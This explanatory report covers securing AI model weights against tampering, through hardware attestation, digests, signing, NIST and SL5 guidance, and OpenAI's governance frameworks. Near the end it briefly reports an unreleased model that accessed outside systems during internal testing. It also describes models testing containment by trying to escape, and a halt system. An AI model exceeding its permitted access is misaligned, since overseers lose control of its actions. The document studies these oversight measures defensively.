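With hardware attestation, a chip signs a statement about the software that started on its machine. *Silicon-Level Sovereignty* (2026) describes the underlying idea, called a hardware root of trust, as anchoring security in the physical device instead of in software. At the firm, it could work like this:

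1. The manufacturer puts a private key in a chip, where the server's software cannot read it.
2. When the server starts, each piece of software computes the digest of the next piece before running it. The chip adds each digest to a running value.
3. The firm's checking service sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number together with the running value, so an attacker cannot reuse an old answer.
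4. The service compares the running value with the one it expects from approved firmware and software. If they match, it gives the server the credentials to serve customers.

If r is the running value and c the next piece of software, the chip computes

r′ = H(r ‖ H(c))

where H is a hash function and ‖ means joining end to end. A different piece of firmware, or the same pieces in a different order, produces a different final value. Google's BAB also makes a job's credentials depend on a check, but attestation extends that check to the machine beneath the job. Eclypsium recommends it before any sensitive work runs on AI hardware.

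Attestation at startup does not detect later changes, and approved firmware with an undiscovered flaw passes the check. Hardware that isolates and encrypts a program's memory can keep a compromised operating system out of that memory while the model runs. Egan's *Trusted Hardware for AI Workloads* lists what large groups of AI processors still need for this, including efficient remote attestation, secure connections between processors and better memory protection.

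Banerjee and Aarne's periodic comparison of the running model with a reference digest would ideally use a hardware-enforced channel. Otherwise, an attacker who controls the server could make the checking program report the expected digest. Even a trustworthy daily check could miss an attacker who changed the weights for ten minutes between checks and then restored them. The check also can't cover the model's temporary working data, which changes with every question and so has no fixed digest.

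### Is write access the wrong thing to protect?

Banerjee and Aarne rank poisoned data above direct changes to the weights, and an outsider can poison public data without access to the firm's registry. A sceptic could fairly object that a firm that spends its whole security budget on the registry and never checks its training data is guarding against the less likely attack.

But the ranking depends partly on how easily developers can detect direct changes, which depends on trusted digests and checkpoints. Without them, write access is the attacker's best option. An attacker can test an edited model privately and put it into production the same day, whereas someone who poisons data has to wait for the next training run and hope the poison works. Controlling write access removes the quicker and more reliable method.

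Signing the model files also shortens an investigation. Suppose version 42 starts giving some customers other people's addresses. The investigators load the signed files on a clean server with the same hardware and software as production, and repeat the logged conversations several times. If the fault returns, it was very probably in the model when the firm signed it, so they examine the training data, the starting model and everyone who could change the training code. Otherwise, they check the production server's memory, firmware and software libraries.

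This comparison works only because the digests show that the clean server has the same files that production loaded. If trainers could overwrite files and the servers did not check them, someone might have replaced version 42 for a week and then restored the original. The investigators would test the original, find nothing wrong and still have to suspect everyone with write access.

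## What standards ask for and what AI developers report

So far the firm has set its own rules for releasing models. It could check whether they are strict enough by comparing them with official guidance and with what leading AI developers say they do.

The closest official guidance is *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST SP 800-218A; Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024). It adds advice on AI models to the Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF), NIST's general guidance for software producers. The AI advice is voluntary, and Booth and colleagues call it a starting point, not a checklist. They expect each organisation to adapt or omit parts of it, depending on its risks.

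They also label each piece of advice. A recommendation is something an organisation should do, and a consideration is something it should consider doing.

### NIST's advice on weights and registries

| Subject | Advice | Label | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry permissions | Apply least privilege to model registries and training pipelines | Recommendation | High |
| Registry changes | Continuously monitor changes to models in the registry | Recommendation | High |
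| Access to weights | Permit only indirect access | Recommendation | High |
| Human access to weights | Prevent it completely | Consideration | High |
| Extra protection for weights | Add measures that match the risk, such as hashes, signatures and multi-party authorisation | Recommendation | High |
| Evidence for users | Supply hashes or signatures for the model and its components, and sign changes to the model | Recommendation | Medium |
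| Provenance | Track the origin of the model, its components and its derivatives | Recommendation | Medium |

NIST assigns priorities to broader tasks, and each item takes the priority of its task. An item that is only a consideration can therefore be listed as "high" priority.

The firm's table of rights already applies least privilege to the registry. Its alarm for unexpected alias changes covers part of the monitoring, but NIST's advice concerns changes to the models themselves, so the firm should also watch for writes to the files of registered versions. Booth and colleagues also recommend continuously monitoring the integrity of weights and configuration settings. The firm could do this by recomputing the digests of its stored files every night. At 2 gigabytes a second, checking ten versions of 1.4 terabytes each would take just under two hours.

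NIST also recommends monitoring development systems for plaintext secrets. Such monitoring might have found the keys that Amazon's SageMaker library exposed in model descriptions.

The advice on indirect access is stricter than the firm's current rules. NIST does not define "indirect", but the term most naturally means that people should reach the weights only through a program that holds them. The firm's evaluators already work this way by sending questions to a test server, but its trainers can read the weights directly. To follow the advice, the firm would have to remove the trainers' read access and let them start runs and investigate faults through approved programs.

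Preventing all human access would go further. It would have to apply even to administrators, but someone would still have to repair the file store when it breaks. The firm could reasonably adopt the recommendation now and treat the consideration as a longer-term aim.

Booth and colleagues recommend extra measures in proportion to the risk, and they list hashes, signatures and multi-party authorisation only as examples, alongside encryption and systems cut off from outside networks. A company could therefore add encryption alone and say that it had followed the recommendation. Encryption keeps the weights secret, but an insider whose account can write encrypted files could still replace them.

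NIST's advice on evidence for users is firmer, but either hashes or signatures satisfy it, so a company could supply only a hash. The firm's release record goes further than NIST recommends here, because it is signed and names the two people who approved the model.

### The missing deployment stage

NIST's SP 800-218A covers model development, including evaluating models and building them into other software, but not deployment or operation. It therefore tells the firm to protect its registry and produce digests or signatures, but doesn't explain how the firm's servers should check them before loading version 42. It also gives no rule for rejecting an old version that has a valid signature.

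For this later stage, *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, by the US research organisation RAND, recommends limiting access to weights by role, keeping them on secure servers instead of local devices, and encrypting them in storage and in transit. RAND mentions that altered weights can make a model perform worse or enable targeted attacks, but for five of its six controls for deployed weights, it lists only theft or copying as threats. None of the six requires a server to compare the weights with an approved digest, so the firm needs its own rule for that.

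### Whether NIST has revised the guide

The last entry in the document history from NIST (2024) is the final version of SP 800-218A, dated 26 July 2024. The project's main page, NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework*, still listed that guide as final in April 2026.

The general framework it builds on is being revised. *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025) is a draft from December 2025. NIST planned to finish it by 31 March 2026, but on 13 April the project page still listed version 1.1 as the final version.

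The draft adds a practice on reliable updates, under which producers should test updates before delivering them and customers should preferably control when each one arrives. If a company selling access to a model followed this advice, its customers could stay on version 41 until they had tested version 42 themselves.

### The overlays for "super intelligence" systems

NIST also publishes SP 800-53, a large catalogue of security controls that many organisations already use. An overlay adapts the catalogue to one kind of system by selecting controls, changing them and filling in details. An overlay could, for example, turn the general advice on multi-party authorisation into a control that lists the actions two people must approve. An auditor can test such a control more easily than a recommendation to add measures in proportion to risk.

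NIST is preparing a series of overlays for AI, originally called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS). On 20 October 2026 it renamed the project *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (COSIS). The change follows an executive order of 29 September that requires US government agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". Documents NIST had already issued keep the old wording, so readers may need to search for the project's papers under both names.

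The standard was still unfinished after the change of name. NIST lists a concept paper from August 2025 and an annotated outline from January 2026. The outline covers predictive AI, meaning systems that forecast or classify, such as those that assess loan applications. It does not cover the firm's language model.

One of the five proposed overlays is for AI developers. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes a mapping between the SP 800-53 controls and two existing documents, SP 800-218A and a draft guide on the misuse of powerful models. The mapping would show developers which controls protect each model artefact, saving work for companies that already follow SP 800-53. NIST plans to produce it only if it has the resources, so for now developers have to make these connections themselves.

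### The SL5 draft standard

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, has written its own overlay, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). It is a preliminary draft, version 0.1, from March 2026. Its name comes from RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, which defined five security levels by the attackers each should stop, from amateurs at SL1 to the top-priority operations of the most capable states at SL5.

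Thiergart and colleagues compare such an operation to 1,000 experts working for years with as much as $1 billion. Their main example of a target is a laboratory whose models can carry out AI research with almost no human involvement. An ordinary firm does not need this level of protection for a customer service model, but some of the rules would suit the firm on a smaller scale.

The Task Force wants leading developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and new chip features, and leaves most ordinary controls to later versions.

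#### Isolated systems for weights

Thiergart and colleagues divide a developer's systems into two zones. The larger network has no connection to the outside world. It contains "weight enclaves", which hold the most sensitive models and the machines that train, run or study them. Each enclave sits in a single building and has no direct network link to any other enclave.

Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave. At 100 kilobytes a second, copying out a 1.4-terabyte model would take at least 162 days. A thief who first quantised the weights from 16 bits to 4 would still need about 40 days. The limit works even if nobody notices the theft, as long as the model is much larger than the answers that legitimately leave the enclave.

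This limit on outbound data is effective against theft but does little against tampering. A targeted edit such as PoisonGPT's would travel into the enclave, so the limit would not apply to it. The edit is also small, since it consists of one column and one row of numbers, which take up less than 100 kilobytes for that model.

#### Signed code and dual authorisation

Other rules make tampering harder. Programs can run in an enclave only if they are on an approved list and have been tested and signed. Engineers cannot write and run code there interactively. The AI chips must also check signatures before running any code, including the small programs that perform individual calculations, and must reject firmware that the manufacturer has not signed. An intruder would therefore need a signed program that can edit the weights.

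Researchers can still experiment with new code in the larger network, outside the enclaves. The draft separates research from production much as the firm does, but with physical barriers as well as permissions.

The rule on dual authorisation requires two people to approve sensitive actions. Each organisation decides which actions are sensitive, with emphasis on operations involving its most sensitive models and the keys that protect them. For operations on weights, at least one of the two people must be a custodian with the highest level of vetting. Technical controls must enforce the rule, for example by splitting a key so that neither person can use it alone.

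An organisation could therefore require two people to copy weights but only one to change the production alias. If the firm adopts a two-person rule, the rule should explicitly cover promotion, deletion and any change to a stored version. The underlying NIST text suggests rotating approvers to reduce collusion and considering what happens when an immediate response is needed, which is also a difficulty for the firm's emergency procedure.

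#### Integrity as well as secrecy

Thiergart and colleagues name confidentiality, integrity and availability as their aims. Besides the rules on signed code, they require developers to hold all outside data in a separate staging area until it passes automated screening. People review anything the screening flags. Developers also record which version of the detector screened which data, so they can rescan old data after the detector improves.

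The draft does not present this as a solution to poisoned training data. Thiergart and colleagues consider the best available detection methods insufficient against sophisticated attackers, and say it is an open question whether better ones are feasible.

The SL5 draft has no rule that requires developers to hash or sign weights. It requires signatures for code, and weights are normally stored as data. Chaudhuri and colleagues at Google regard models as programs, but a developer who read the rule literally could sign every program in an enclave and leave the weight files unsigned. If someone with the necessary access then replaced those files, the signed programs would load the substitute.

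The draft may omit a signing rule because it focuses on measures that take years, such as building a shielded data centre. A company can introduce a signed manifest much faster, and later versions of the draft may add the rule. Until then, a developer who follows the draft should combine it with a format such as OpenSSF Model Signing. This is especially important for the encrypted drives that carry large amounts of data between enclaves, because the receiving enclave must confirm that it has the intended model.

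Outside confirmation is also weak, because a company's own security chief can certify that its buildings meet the requirements. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether this self-certification gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation.

Security staff from several AI developers helped shape the draft. The people named in its acknowledgements include Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, and Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer. According to the acknowledgements, the people listed do not necessarily endorse the contents. Their help also does not commit their employers to follow the draft.

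### EU requirements and OpenAI's framework

Legal requirements have led developers to put more of their practices in writing. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, is the company's public account of how it complies with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. According to OpenAI, the EU requires it to ensure adequate cybersecurity protection for the models that the AI Act covers.

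"Adequate" is open to interpretation, and the measures OpenAI lists in response deal more clearly with access than with tampering. OpenAI protects unreleased weights with encryption, continuous monitoring, multi-factor authentication, multi-party approval and detailed logs. Only authorised staff can reach the weights through other programs, and OpenAI limits how much they can request. It also screens employees and contractors, watches for unusual internal activity and runs models in isolated environments.

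OpenAI names integrity as one of its aims, and several of these measures would hinder an insider who wanted to change a model. But the list, which OpenAI says is not exhaustive, contains no digest, signature or other check that would reveal changed weights. It also leaves unclear whether multi-party approval is needed to download weights, to replace them, or both.

The measures for weights also refer specifically to unreleased models. This makes sense if the main concern is theft before publication, but a model that millions of people already use needs at least as much protection against unauthorized changes as an unreleased one.

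Outside assessors check some of OpenAI's security. The framework mentions certification under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and SOC 2 Type II audits, in which an auditor examines how well a company's controls worked over a period. These checks are stronger evidence than a policy alone, but they cover a broad security programme, and the framework does not report whether an auditor tried to overwrite a stored model or move a production label.

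### OpenAI's reviews before release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by employees and release to outside users. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage.

The first review matters because employees can use a model that can access the internet and company systems. Before they do, OpenAI tests whether the model behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions. This internal step would also count as a release under SLSA's definition of publishing. The firm could add a similar step by creating a "staff" alias between "research" and "production", with its own tests and approvals.

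OpenAI tightened its safeguards after the July break-in at Hugging Face, so they mainly restrict what models can do. During research, models train without live internet access, and teams of models test the barriers by trying to escape. A system called Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt the job. If Control Room is unavailable, output from OpenAI's most capable research models stops, EconoTimes reports. Similarly, in the strict mode of the KServe proposal, a server does not start if it cannot complete its checks.

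These safeguards can also protect stored models by keeping an AI agent inside its test environment, where it cannot reach the registry. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in August it was tightening permissions across its research systems after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during internal testing. Tighter permissions also help protect against human intruders.

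A safety review is different from a check on files. At the firm, each approval refers to a digest of the model's weights, so it does not carry over if the weights are replaced. An outside reader of OpenAI's policies would want to know whether its reviews are also tied to a digest.

#### Who makes the final decision

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs before deployment. The company's leaders make the final decision to approve or reject its recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions. Banerjee and Aarne's concern about executives applies here, since leaders can overrule the specialists. How well the board committee can check the leaders depends on whether it learns of a rejected recommendation before or after the model's release.

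OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its safety rules, so this division of authority may change. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, OpenAI described safety cases as an aspiration and said it was still working on a framework for them. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. A good safety case for a release would need evidence that the deployed files are the ones the argument describes.

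### What outsiders have checked

OpenAI's statements have different kinds of support:

| Subject | Support | Unanswered question |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-party approval and logging for unreleased weights | Stated policy | Does approval cover changing the weights, or only reading them? |
| The security programme as a whole | Outside audits and certification | Did anyone test who can overwrite a stored model? |
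| Safety review before each new stage | Stated policy | Does each approval identify the exact files? |
| Behaviour of the most capable models | Tests by outside parties, according to OpenAI | Did the testers use the same files as the public? |

In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would work inside the company to evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. The arrangement includes a secure on-site workspace and rules for publishing results and settling disputes. The assessors could learn much more than a reader of published policies, but a study of how a model behaves may not cover who can change its stored weights.

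METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It found shared features, such as plans for internal and external oversight, but stressed that each policy takes its own approach to risk. OpenAI's policies therefore do not show what Anthropic or Google DeepMind does.

Google has published more technical detail about integrity than OpenAI's framework contains, including descriptions of Binary Authorization for Borg and, in a 2024 paper by Chaudhuri and colleagues, of model digests and signing plans. These are also the company's own accounts, and they describe Google's systems in general rather than a safety commitment by Google DeepMind.

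Some independent studies compare companies' written policies. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies against 65 weighted criteria, which cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks and who is responsible for them. Such a study can show whether one company promises more than another, which is useful because new laws increasingly rely on these frameworks. But the researchers assessed commitments rather than practice, so a company could score well even if many of its engineers can overwrite a production model.

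A developer could let outsiders test these controls without giving them the weights. It could give an assessor the signed digest of the model that passed its safety review, then let the assessor watch a production server compute the digest of the files it loads. The assessor could also use an ordinary engineer's account to try to replace a harmless test model and move its alias. If the attempt failed and set off an alarm that reached the security team, that would be better evidence than a written policy.
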